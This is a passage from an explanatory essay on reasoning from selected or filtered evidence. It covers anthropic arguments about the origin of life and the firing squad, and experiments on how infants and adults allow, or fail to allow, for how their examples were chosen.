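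Davis chose this measure to keep the arithmetic easy, and tells readers to be sceptical of the model's assumptions. Still, the model shows how a newcomer could go wrong by counting reports. There are nine green reports for every three blue ones, so the facts would seem to favour the Greens by 3 to 1, but the reports contain three different facts of each colour. Hearing from more people in the same city does not correct this mistake, because they all face the same punishment.

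Davis suggests that people who cannot report everything should at least let others know how they select, if they can do so safely. The essay's slogan is "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because a listener who knows the selection rule can allow for it, as with the coin seller.

### Can anyone do the calculation?

You can easily list everything you might have seen from the coin seller. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that Bayesian updating on filtered evidence faces a formal obstacle when the range of possible statements is richer, even if the speaker is honest and predictable.

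Demski's listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a computer program could produce, and is certain of anything the speaker asserts. The listener also avoids outright contradiction, so the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1. Demski concludes that no program could calculate this listener's beliefs.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, one after another. Eventually the listener becomes more than 50% sure that the speaker is going through exactly this list. For each theorem, including those not yet recited, the listener is then more than 50% sure that the speaker will assert it. Because the speaker never asserts anything false, the listener must also be more than 50% sure that the theorem is true, and less than 50% sure of its negation. A program that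 calculated these beliefs could therefore separate all the statements that the axioms prove from those they refute.

Logicians have long known that no program can do this. Given any program that answers "yes" or "no" to every statement, you can construct a statement S that is true exactly when the program answers "no" to S. If the program answers "no", then S is true and you can prove it from the axioms by going through the program's steps, so the program should have answered "yes". If it answers "yes", you can refute S from the axioms in the same way, so the program should have answered "no".

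One critic replied that the trouble comes from requiring the listener to work out immediately everything that follows from a theory about the speaker, which is too much to ask of anyone, and not from honesty. To know why a speaker said one thing, the critic argued, you might have to know everything they will ever say. Demski answered that the Bayesian notion of belief does not allow for consequences you have not worked out yet, but he largely accepted the point about the speaker's reasons. He agreed that the argument is more of a challenge to orthodox Bayesians than news to people who already study reasoners with limited computing power.

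The critic seems right about where the difficulty comes from. But the listener could easily have predicted the recital. The impossible demand arose only when the listener had to infer what is true from what the speaker would say, as anyone who learns from filtered evidence must. That inference is manageable when there are few possible reports. The coin seller can show anything from zero to ten heads, so there are only eleven.

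## What if you could not have observed anything else?

Evidence can be selected without anyone, such as a salesman, deciding what to show you. In 1939 the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined an ichthyologist, a scientist who studies fish, examining a catch from the ocean. In the passage, which the history website MacTutor reproduces, the ichthyologist concludes that all sea creatures are at least two inches long and have gills.

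If the holes in the net are two inches wide, anything smaller slips through, so the catch is no evidence about whether smaller creatures exist. It is better evidence about gills, because the net would also have caught large creatures without gills. Eddington compared the catch to physical science, and the net to the senses and ideas that scientists use to obtain it.

*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) discusses a simpler version. A pond holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and your net always catches exactly one. Suppose 90% of the fish are large in the first case and 10% in the second. If the net can hold fish of any size, catching a large one favours the first case by 9 to 1. If small fish escape through the holes, you were certain to catch a large one in either case, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The holes have the same effect as a targeted search for a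 large fish.

This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises because only some states of the world allow the observation, or the observer, to exist. It suggests a rule: *if an observation was certain under every hypothesis, given that you observe anything at all, it favours none of them.*

### The firing squad

In 1989, the philosopher John Leslie described a case that is awkward for this rule. In Kotzen's version, you face a firing squad whose members either intend to miss you or will fire at random in your direction. They fire, and you survive. You could not have observed your own death, so if you observed any outcome, it was certain to be your survival. According to the rule, you have learned nothing about what the squad intended, which is hard to believe.

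Suppose one squad in 100 intends to miss and always does, while a prisoner who faces any other squad has a one in 1,000 chance of surviving. Of 100,000 prisoners, 1,000 face a squad that intends to miss, and they all survive. About 99 of the other 99,000 also survive. About 91% of the survivors therefore faced a squad that intended to miss, but a survivor who followed the rule would still put the probability of having faced one at 1%.

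The philosopher Elliott Sober defended the rule and held that it applies to the prisoner too. You have to use your total evidence, which includes the fact that you are there to observe the result. Ignoring this would be like ignoring the holes in the net. A bystander can infer that the squad probably intended to miss, because the bystander could have seen the prisoner die.

Sober was mainly interested in an argument that someone designed the universe. Physical constants, such as the strength of gravity, seem to allow life only if they fall within narrow ranges. Some philosophers argue that such values are more likely if a designer chose them than if they arose by chance. Sober replied that nobody could have observed values outside those ranges.

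Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, notes that this argument treats the constants as fixed for as long as the universe lasts. He allows that if chance could change them from moment to moment, a designer would arguably make our observations more probable than chance would. This suggests a way to accept the prisoner's inference but reject the argument for design. The prisoner was alive before the shots and might not have survived them, whereas nobody was alive before the constants had their values.

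Kotzen doubts that it matters whether you existed beforehand. Suppose you learn that doctors once put the fertilised egg that became you in a dish, and either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. You could not have wondered at the time what would happen, but your existence still seems to be evidence that they were careful.

Weisberg (2005) argues in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* that Sober was confused about which information to treat as background. In Kotzen's summary, Weisberg would include as background only conditional statements about what you could not have observed. The prisoner can take for granted "if I die, I will not observe it", which does not make survival any more likely, but not "I am observing something", which is true only if the prisoner survived.

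### Background or evidence?

Kotzen would count the fact that you are observing as part of the evidence. Let E be what you observe, I the facts about how you came to observe it, and H a hypothesis. The rule takes I for granted and compares hypotheses by P(E | H and I). Kotzen compares them by the probability of E and I together:

P(E and I | H) = P(I | H) × P(E | H and I)

You can leave out the first factor if it is the same for every hypothesis, as it is in the net example, where you were equally likely to use a net with large holes whichever fish were in the pond. In the prisoner's case the first factor differs. It is 1 if the squad intended to miss and 1/1,000 if it fired at random. The second factor is 1 for both kinds of squad, so survival favours an intentional miss by 1,000 to 1.

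Kotzen also imagines a research assistant who knows what is in the pond and wants you to catch a fish of whichever size is more common. He brings a net with large holes if most of the fish are large, and one with small holes if most are small. You get the net with large holes and catch a large fish. You could not have caught a small one with that net, so the catch gives you no new evidence about the pond. But you could already infer from the net that most of the fish are large.

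Treating I as evidence also avoids having to decide how much to take for granted. If you take for granted every fact about how you made the observation, including that your net brought up a large fish, then a large fish was certain whatever the pond and the net were like. By the same reasoning, no observation could ever be evidence for anything. Defenders of the rule therefore need a principled limit on what to take for granted. Kotzen doesn't need one, because including a fact twice in the evidence makes no difference.

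Kotzen seems right about the prisoner, given the count of survivors. He concludes only that this objection to the argument for a designed universe fails. The argument may have other faults.

His method also requires you to say exactly what I is. Suppose 10,000 prisoners face squads that all have the same orders, and a newspaper looks for a survivor. Even if the orders were to fire at random, there is an over 99.99% chance that at least one prisoner survived. Readers who learn only that the newspaper found a survivor therefore learn almost nothing about the orders. But the survivor was a particular prisoner before anyone fired, and so has 1,000 to 1 evidence that the orders were to miss.

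### Life on Earth

Earth is the only planet known to have life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this fact is no evidence about whether life begins easily on planets like ours, since observers can exist only where life has begun. Brewer (2008) points out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it.

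Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 just because it has already happened. By that reasoning, three heads could never be evidence against a fair coin once they had landed. Whitmire asks instead how probable life on Earth was before it began. He expects the typical time that life takes to begin to be either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable, because the two depend on different physics. If it is much shorter, life on Earth was nearly certain, and if it is much longer, the probability was below one in ten. The existence of life on Earth then favours the shorter time by more than 10 to 1.

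The 2026 paper *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* uses Whitmire's objection to set a lower limit in the Drake equation, a formula for estimating how many civilisations we might detect.

Whitmire compares the origin of life to your own conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If you initially think your parents were equally likely to use contraception or not, your existence makes it 99% likely that they did not.

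That is correct for couples, because some use contraception and others do not, and most children are born to those who do not. But Whitmire asks whether life begins easily on Earth-like planets in general, and the answer is the same for all of them, like the orders to the 10,000 squads. He calculates as if someone had picked Earth before it had life, but we are asking about Earth because we live here. He also gives a version about whether human conception is easy in general. This is closer to the question about planets, but it is much less obvious what your existence shows about it.

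Suppose there are N suitable planets and observers arise on each with probability θ. The probability that there are any observers at all is

1 − (1 − θ)^N

This is the same formula as for the stranger who looks through several balls for a red one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concludes that this formula is also the right likelihood for our existence. If there are a million suitable planets, our existence is evidence against values of θ well below one in a million, but hardly distinguishes among higher values.

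They imagine a reasoner called Alice and multiply two probabilities. The first is the probability that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists, which is proportional to the number of observers. The second is the probability that Alice is the observer whose memories we are analysing, which is one divided by that number. The number of observers cancels, so the product depends only on whether there are any observers.

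The statistician Radford Neal would use only the first probability. A universe with twice as many observers would then be twice as likely to contain you, so your existence would strongly favour abundant life. Brewer and colleagues show that with this approach, if Alice starts with a prior that treats every order of magnitude alike, she can be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she has spent her whole life in a jail cell.

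They consider this conclusion inappropriate, and most people would probably agree. But Neal's method also treats your existence as evidence, as Kotzen recommends, so Kotzen's answer about the prisoner does not settle the question about planets. We have to decide whether the evidence is that *you* exist or only that somebody does. In the second case, the prior matters most. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) likewise find that life on Earth sets only weak lower limits on the probability that life begins on a suitable planet.

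### Life's early start

We could not have found ourselves on a planet without life, but we might have found that life began late. Instead it seems to have begun within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. Many scientists have taken this as a sign that life begins easily.

*Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) tests this with a simple model. While a planet is suitable, life has a constant chance of beginning in any short period, at an average rate of λ per billion years. The probability that it has begun by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt).

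The model also has to allow for the time it took us to evolve. If evolution always needs 3 billion years or more to produce creatures who wonder about the origin of life, they will find that life began early on any planet as young as Earth. Spiegel and Turner therefore divide by the probability that life began early enough for us to be here now:

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

Here a is the time within which life began, and b is the time within which it had to begin. If λ is very high, life almost certainly began within a, so the likelihood is close to 1. If λ is very low, life was equally likely to begin at any moment within b, so the likelihood is a/b. An early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of b/a.

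| Assumptions | a, in billions of years | b, in billions of years | Ratio for a high rate against a low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life began within 10 million years; evolution needs at least 1 billion | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Life began within 200 million years; evolution needs at least 1 billion | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Life began within 800 million years; evolution needs at least 3.1 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
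| Life began within 800 million years; it can begin only on a young planet | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The first row is hypothetical, because there is no direct evidence that life began so quickly. The other rows are all compatible with what Spiegel and Turner knew, so the evidence could be fairly strong or almost worthless.

They then let λ range from 0.001 to 1,000 and try three priors for it. A prior uniform in λ makes a high rate almost certain before any evidence is considered, while one uniform in the average waiting time, 1/λ, makes a low rate almost certain. Life's early start on Earth hardly changes either conclusion. Spiegel and Turner show that an implicit prior like the first accounts almost entirely for the result of an influential 2002 study by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, which found that life was unlikely to be very rare.

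They prefer a prior that gives every power of ten equal probability. With this prior and the assumptions in the second row, the probability that λ is below 1 falls from 50% to about 12%. But the 12% depends on the lowest rate you allow. If you allow rates so low that life would begin only about once in the observable universe, the result is nearly 40%.

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the time that evolution needs as unknown too. He assumes that Earth is habitable for creatures like us for T = 5.3 billion years, of which 0.9 billion remain. He then compares a fast origin of life with a slow one, assuming in both cases that intelligence evolves slowly.

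Let L be the time between Earth becoming habitable and the oldest trace of life. Life may have begun at any point in that period, so the time it took to begin and the time it then took to produce us are each uncertain by L. If both steps are slow but both happened within T, every pair of times that adds up to less than T is equally probable. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with area T²/2. The pairs that fit Earth's history fill a square with area L², so the probability of that history is 2L²/T². If life instead begins almost at once and only intelligence is slow, the probability is L/T. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the ratio in favour of a fast origin:

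T / (2L)

This ratio is a minimum, because it rises if intelligence evolves faster. The oldest undisputed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old and give a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. Kipping also finds weak support, about 3 to 2, for the view that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted.

A 2024 study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping uses this date in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) and finds a ratio of 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often call strong evidence. The ratio stays above 11 to 1 however long Earth remains habitable. He warns that the new date may be wrong and that conditions like those on the early Earth may be rare.

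The result also depends on the assumption that life could have begun at any time. If life can begin only on a young planet, as in the last row of the table, it had to begin early or not at all. Limiting the origin of life to the first 500 million years in Kipping's model reduces the ratio from 13 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The prior matters too. With a ratio of 13 to 1, someone who began with even odds would be 93% sure of a fast origin, but someone who began by thinking a slow origin 100 times as probable as a fast one would still think it nearly eight times as probable.

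Researchers also differ about what to take as given. Brewer and colleagues split the likelihood into three factors: the probability that anyone exists, the probability that we are here at this point in Earth's history, and the probability that life began when it did, given that we are here now. Brewer's 2008 paper used only the third factor, while Kipping in effect used the last two.

For example, suppose life began exactly 0.5 billion years after Earth formed and could have begun at any time in 10 billion years. The rate that fits best is about two per billion years. The third factor alone favors this rate over a very low one by about 3 to 1, and the last two factors together favor it by about 7 to 1. The first factor counts only against rates so low that there would probably be no life anywhere. Any of these calculations can be right if the prior already includes what the likelihood leaves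 out. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be rare.

Their model assumes that a planet with life has the same number of observers no matter when life began. If an early start leads to more observers, then most observers will see an early start even if early starts are unusual, which makes the evidence weaker.

The same method applies to the kind of star we orbit. Most stars are M dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the Sun. If most observers lived near M dwarfs, we would probably live near one too. We don't, which is some evidence that most observers don't either, but only as much evidence as one ball drawn without looking would give. There could still be about as many observers near M dwarfs as near stars like the Sun.

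A second origin of life would be much better evidence because, as Spiegel and Turner note, we had to find life on our own planet but not anywhere else. Suppose life began independently on Mars within half a billion years of conditions there becoming suitable, and the same rate applied to both planets. Under their preferred prior, the probability that λ is below 1 would drop to about 1%, even if you allowed the extremely low rates that made it nearly 40% before.

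What we find on Mars would be such good evidence because we can choose to look there without knowing whether it has life. If astronomers searched a million distant planets and announced only that they had found life on one of them, we would learn much less, just as we learn less from a story when it comes from a very large pool of people.

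## Do people allow for how examples were selected?

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how the examples were selected. Infants sometimes seem to, while university students often don't. But the studies measure different things. Research on learning mostly tests how far people extend a word or property, such as whether they take a new word to cover all dogs or only Dalmatians. Research on judgement often has people estimate a population frequency, such as the share of red balls in an urn.

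### Learning a word from three dogs

Suppose you are learning a language at a show with 100 dogs, ten of them Dalmatians. Your host calls a Dalmatian a "fep" three times. The word might mean "Dalmatian" or "dog".

Perhaps your host wanted to show you some feps, and picked each one at random from all the feps at the show. Psychologists call this *strong sampling*, because the examples come from within the concept. If a concept h has |h| members, each pick has probability 1/|h|, so n independent picks have probability

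1/|h|^n

The three Dalmatians therefore have probability 1/10^3 if "fep" means "Dalmatian" and 1/100^3 if it means "dog". The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian", up from 10 to 1 after the first example. This is the *size principle*. When several concepts fit all the examples, the examples favour the smallest concept, and each further example that fits them all strengthens the preference.

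Perhaps instead you pointed to dogs at random and your host told you whether each was a fep. This is *weak sampling*, in which someone draws items from the whole population and then labels them. You had a 1/100^3 chance of pointing to those three Dalmatians whatever the word means, and "yes" is the right answer under both meanings. The likelihood is the same for every concept that fits, so the examples give you no reason to prefer one over another. To learn that poodles are not feps, you would have to point to a poodle and hear "no".

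In the urn example, a random draw was informative and a search for red usually was not. Here you learn more from the search, because if "fep" meant "dog", a host looking for feps would have picked some other breed, such as a poodle, nine times in ten.

Preschool children seem to allow for how examples were selected. In 2007 the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum gave them three labelled examples of an unfamiliar kind of object. As Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) recount in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, the children limited the new word to the narrowest category that fitted the examples only if they had clear signs that someone had chosen them to illustrate the word.

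### Babies and boxes of balls

Babies tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Xu and Vashti Garcia used this in 2008 to test eight-month-olds, in an experiment that Denison, Reed and Xu (2012) describe. An experimenter took a few balls, most of them red, out of a covered box and then uncovered it. The babies looked longer if the rest of the balls were mostly white, with nine white balls for every red one, than if they were mostly red. When the experimenter took the balls from a pocket instead, the contents of the box made no such difference. The babies apparently expected the balls to resemble the contents of the box only if the balls had come from the box.

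A year later, Xu and Stephanie Denison tested whether babies also take account of what the person drawing the balls wants. Eleven-month-olds first learned that an experimenter liked red balls. *Xu and Denison 2009*, on the website How Emotions Are Made, reports that when she could see into the box, the babies were surprised if she didn't pick red ones. When she wore a blindfold, they were surprised if the balls she picked didn't match the mix in the box. Older children can also reason in the other direction, concluding from an unrepresentative handful that the person who took it likes that kind of object.

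Gweon and colleagues combined the two questions in a study of 15-month-olds. An experimenter took one to three blue balls from a box of 16 and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak. An infant who squeezed it presumably expected it to squeak like the blue ones.

The blue balls' squeaking could mean that all the balls in the box squeak or that only the blue ones do. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box and n the number the experimenter took. If all the balls squeak, the probability that all n would be blue is β^n, whether she was picking squeaky balls or any balls. If only blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 if she was picking squeaky balls and β^n if she was picking any. Let α be the infant's prior probability that she was picking squeaky ones. The likelihood ratio for "all squeak" against "only blue ones squeak" is then

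β^n / (α + (1 − α)β^n)

The lower this ratio, the less reason there is to squeeze the yellow ball. The table sets α at 1/2, except in the last two rows, where the experimenter's behaviour showed how she was choosing.

| What the infant saw | Likelihood ratio for "all squeak" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls from a box that was three quarters blue | 0.59 | 80% |
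| One blue ball from a box that was one quarter blue | 0.40 | 82% |
| Two blue balls from that box | 0.12 | 47% |
| Three blue balls from that box | 0.03 | 33% and 38%, in two groups |
| Three blue balls shaken out of that box | 1.00 | 76% |
| Three blue balls picked with obvious care from the mostly blue box | 0.42 | 73% |

Three blue balls in a row are unlikely to come from a mostly yellow box unless someone is choosing them. Infants who saw three blue balls drawn were much less willing to squeeze the yellow ball than infants who saw one, even though they had seen more squeaking. The number of squeaks did not explain the difference, because infants who saw a single blue ball squeezed six times were just as willing as those who saw it squeezed fewer times.

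Infants who always assumed random picks would have treated every case alike, but these infants did not. They may have assumed the picks were deliberate, or worked out from the balls how the experimenter was choosing. The results fit both explanations about equally well.

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, count more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models of this experiment, depending on which hypotheses one lets the infant consider. They warn that, with so many to choose from, one model's fit to the results is weak evidence that infants calculate anything like it. The differences between the groups don't depend on the model, but the groups had only 15 to 17 infants each. The group that saw the shaken box also differed in more than how the balls were selected, since the experimenter told these infants that the next ball would be theirs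 and then shook the yellow one out as well. No group heard this after seeing her pick three blue balls from the mostly yellow box, so we can't be sure that the random selection made the difference.

Other studies suggest limits to what infants can do. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* notes in its review of earlier work that 12-month-olds have failed to make such inferences when only one ball came out. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* points out that researchers still don't know whether young children judge probability by the share of each kind of object or just compare the numbers.

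Infants also learn from how other people react to a draw. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, an experimenter covered her eyes, drew a ball, and looked at it with or without surprise before showing it to infants of about 15 months. When she had not looked surprised, the infants looked longer at an improbable ball than at a probable one, as in earlier studies. When she had looked surprised, this difference disappeared or reversed.

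### Robins with plaxium

Adults, too, sometimes adjust for how examples were selected. In experiments with 126 people, Lawson and Kalish's *Sample selection and inductive generalization* tested how people generalize an unfamiliar property of animals. Some participants learned about animals that someone had chosen for their species and then found to have the property. Others learned about animals that someone had chosen because they had the property, with the species identified only afterwards. The second group was less willing to extend the property to other species.

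Suppose an aviary is half robins and half sparrows, and you hear that five robins have a substance called plaxium in their blood. If a biologist tested only robins, the five results are equally probable whether or not sparrows have plaxium, so they are no evidence about whether sparrows have it. But if the biologist tested birds at random and told you the species of the first five with plaxium, some could have been sparrows. The probability that all five are robins is 1/32 if all the birds have plaxium and 1 if only robins do, so the results favour "only robins" by 32 to 1.

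People's beliefs about how examples were selected also affect how much they value variety. They are usually more willing to believe that all mammals have a property after hearing that lions and mice have it than after hearing that lions and tigers do. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues found that this preference was strong when people thought someone had chosen the animals deliberately, and weaker when they thought the choice was random. The difference was mainly in how people treated similar animals. Someone who wanted to tell you that all mammals had the property would be unlikely to choose only lions and tigers, so a deliberate choice of those two suggests that the property is limited to big cats.

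### Typical examples

A chosen example can be more informative than a random one if the person choosing it knows the population and wants to help. Suppose a stranger has counted the balls in an urn and shows you one of whichever colour is more common. If you started with a uniform prior over the share of red balls and the ball is red, you can be certain that most balls are red, and the expected share rises to 3/4. If you had drawn a red ball at random instead, you would be only 75% sure that most were red, and the expected share would be 2/3.

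The difference can be greater for a quantity such as height. If you want to know the average height of men in a country, a man picked at random will typically be several centimetres above or below it, but a guide who knows the country can pick someone of almost exactly average height.

But you have to know what the person choosing is trying to show you. If the stranger likes to surprise people and shows you the rarer colour, a red ball *lowers* the expected share of red balls to 1/4. News organisations often choose stories this way. A typical example also doesn't show the variation, so someone who wants you to know that a box is mostly blue might do better to show you two blue balls and a yellow one. As Gweon and colleagues point out, three blue balls would not distinguish this box from one that was entirely blue.

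Children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. If someone tries a few parts at random and one squeaks, you learn nothing about the parts they did not try. But if a teacher who knows the toy demonstrates only the squeak, you have reason to think there is nothing else to find. Children who had seen a teacher do this explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions. They made the same reasonable inference that a buyer makes from a seller's silence, but it was wrong because the teacher had not shown them everything.

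### One welfare recipient

People seem much worse at allowing for selection when they have to judge how common something is. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a vivid account of one welfare recipient, telling some that the case was highly typical and others that it was highly atypical. They then asked about welfare recipients in general, for example how hard-working they were. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) recount in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* that the story influenced both groups equally.

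This is *selection neglect*, which means treating a selected sample as if it had been drawn at random. Hamill and her colleagues suggested that a vivid case brings similar ones to mind, and these affect people's judgement of the whole group. If so, the problem may lie partly in memory. People also already have opinions about welfare, and a researcher can't say exactly what they should conclude from one story.

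López-Pérez and colleagues avoided both problems by using coloured balls. Each student in their experiment had a virtual urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, returning each one to the urn. It showed the student every red ball it drew, but each blue ball had only a 10% chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many balls in the urn were red and said how confident they were. They could look back at everything they had seen, and could win €10 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right.

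With this filter, most of the visible balls would be red whichever of the three urns a student had. After 50 draws from the 10% urn, the student would have seen about five red balls and four or five blue ones, or just over half red. With the 40% urn, the student would have seen about 20 red balls and three blue ones, or 87% red. With the 60% urn, about 94% of the visible balls would be red.

The study had three groups of 62 students. The computer drew five balls each time and showed only some of them. One group knew the rule for choosing which balls to show. Another knew that the computer showed only some of the five, but not how it chose them. The third did not know that any draws were hidden.

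| | Knew the rule | Knew only that some draws were hidden | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses of 60% red | 31.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Average guess, all rounds | 38.2% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Average guess, last round | 36.6% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Students who won the €10 | 54.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% |

The 60% guess should have been right a third of the time. Students who knew the rule chose it about that often, and their average guess in the last round almost exactly matched the average urn. The other two groups chose it more than half the time, and did so more often as the rounds went on.

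Knowing that some draws were hidden made no significant difference to students' guesses and didn't make them more cautious. Average confidence was similar in all three groups and rose as the experiment continued, even though the visible balls looked less and less like a random sample. A student who had seen 20 red balls and three blue ones knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Even from that urn, 23 random draws would include at least 20 red balls only about once in 200 times.

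The students who didn't know the rule could not have calculated the right answer, because different urns with different filters can produce the same visible balls, so guessing 60% was not obviously foolish. Their clearer mistake was being as confident as the students who knew the rule.

About 60% of the guesses in the two less informed groups were exactly what someone would guess if they took the visible balls for a random sample. López-Pérez and colleagues tested whether the students were instead making a rough correction by adding one, two or three imaginary blue balls in each round. These rules matched fewer guesses, and the larger the correction, the worse the match. Having studied statistics made no systematic difference. More reflective students, as measured by a test of trick questions, followed the visible balls more consistently, so they were more likely to overestimate the share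 of red.

Only 57% of the guesses by students who knew the rule were the best available, and about one in six fitted the visible balls better than they fitted the full set of draws. But these mistakes did not bias their guesses towards red overall. Each group took part in only one session, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

### Numbers that do not appear on the screen

In other experiments, people knew the selection rule and still neglected it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. This hid most of the evidence against their first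 guess.

In one task, the first number was 150, so most people guessed that the average was above 100. They then saw 110, 150 and 110. The average of the four visible numbers is 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

People gave an average answer of 119. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the average answer was 110. The first group could have worked out any information that the 70s added.

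The average of 119 is misleading, because few people corrected halfway. Enke estimated each person's usual method from eight tasks and found that about 60% either corrected fully or just averaged the numbers on the screen. They had all passed a test on how the computer chose what to show, so those who averaged the visible numbers had known the rule, at least at the start. Six practice tasks, with the right answer given after each, did not reduce this neglect of how the numbers were selected.

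Enke then tested whether people couldn't make the correction or never thought of it. In one version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so there was no bias to correct. The expected average of the four hidden numbers was 100, so a good estimate was halfway between 100 and the visible average. Many people still reported the visible average, which means they were ignoring the hidden numbers whether or not selection was involved.

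In another version, the correction was equally easy in both conditions, because every hidden number had to be 70 whenever people guessed high. The rest of the task was harder in the complex condition, where the visible numbers included ones such as 104, 128 and 136, than in the simple condition, where they were all 70 or 130. People neglected the hidden numbers much more in the complex condition, although they spent longer on it. In a third version, a short reminder to think about the numbers not on the screen cut neglect by about half. Both results suggest that many people could have made the correction if they had thought of it.

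### Other people's investments

When you learn from other people's choices, you usually see the results only of what they chose to do, even though nobody is deliberately hiding the rest. People who decided against starting a restaurant, for example, have no results to report. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested whether people allow for this.

In their laboratory game, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Investing cost €1 and returned €3.40 if the project succeeded, so it was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 29%. Each player saw one of the dice. If it showed s, the chance of success was (s² − s)/200, which is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. Players who cared only about their average winnings should have invested only when they saw a 9 or 10, which happens 20% of the time.

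Players also saw how earlier projects had turned out, but only those that others had invested in after looking at a different die. Suppose those investors invested whenever their die showed at least 6. If your die shows a 6, your chance of success is 15%. But among the projects they invested in where your die showed a 6, 30% succeeded, because their die was high too. A player who treats 30% as their own chance of success will invest when they shouldn't.

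Each version of the game had 48 players. In the last five rounds, players who saw the results of every project invested 28% of the time, while those who saw only the results of projects that others had invested in did so 36% of the time. The figure rose to about 42% when a robot that could see all three dice, and so invested only in successes, replaced one of the other players. The robot's better decisions made the visible results look better, which misled the players learning from them.

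The bias almost disappeared when all the players saw the same die. Other players' decisions then depended only on a number that you could also see, so among projects with the same number, those they had invested in were no better than the rest. Statisticians call this condition missing at random.

All these players knew how the dice determined success. Other players, who did not know this and could judge only from the record, invested even more.

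In a second experiment, held online, Barron and colleagues compared how people invested in the game with how they invested in two lotteries with stated chances of success. One lottery used the correct chances and the other used the misleading ones from the record. Of 202 people, 47% made the same number of investments in the game as in the misleading lottery, and another 25% made more. Only 3% clearly matched the correct lottery. Leading questions did little to reduce the bias, and neither did an extra table showing how many projects earlier players had invested in. Using two dice instead of three reduced the bias, but a lot of it remained.

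These figures probably exaggerate selection neglect. Players in the three-dice game also invested too much when they saw no record, perhaps because the chances are hard to work out. The laboratory comparison is better evidence because the players who saw the full record had to reason about the same dice.

Selection neglect also affects people with relevant experience. Investment companies tend to advertise their most successful funds, and in 2009 Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer found that both novice and expert investors responded to the advertisements as if the funds had not been selected. In another experiment, by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were too trusting when someone chose not to reveal a number, and guessed too high. Such trust is one reason why the unravelling described earlier, in which buyers infer from a seller's silence that the product is bad, may be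 incomplete in practice.

People's own choices can select their evidence too. *The road not taken* describes someone at a party who talks only to people who look friendly. If those conversations go well, this person will keep choosing similar people and never learn whether they misjudged the others. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, people who could choose what to sample from a lopsided set of numbers took too many of the rare ones, so the averages they saw were wrong. Letting them take 20 samples instead of 10 reduced the error.

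### Can people correct for selection?

One interpretation of these results is that people can't correct for selection. The best support comes from the experiments by Enke and by Barron and colleagues, where many participants treated the visible sample as if it had not been selected, even though they knew how the selection worked and had money at stake.

But the students who knew the rule in the urn experiment did correct for it, at least on average. López-Pérez and colleagues think that people can allow for selection but treat a sample as random when they don't know the rule, and they suspect that people also do this when the calculation is complicated. Their task was easy for students who knew the rule, who only had to divide the number of red balls by the number of draws. Enke's participants had to fill in missing numbers and then average six of them, and Barron's had to think about three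 dice and another player's decisions.

I find this second reading more convincing because it also explains why warnings work in some experiments and not in others. Enke's reminder helped people who knew the rule and could easily use it. Telling students that some draws were hidden did not help, because they had no rule to apply. Leading questions did not help Barron's players, who knew the rule but would have found the correction hard to calculate. If people were unable to think about selection, it would be hard to explain why the reminder worked.

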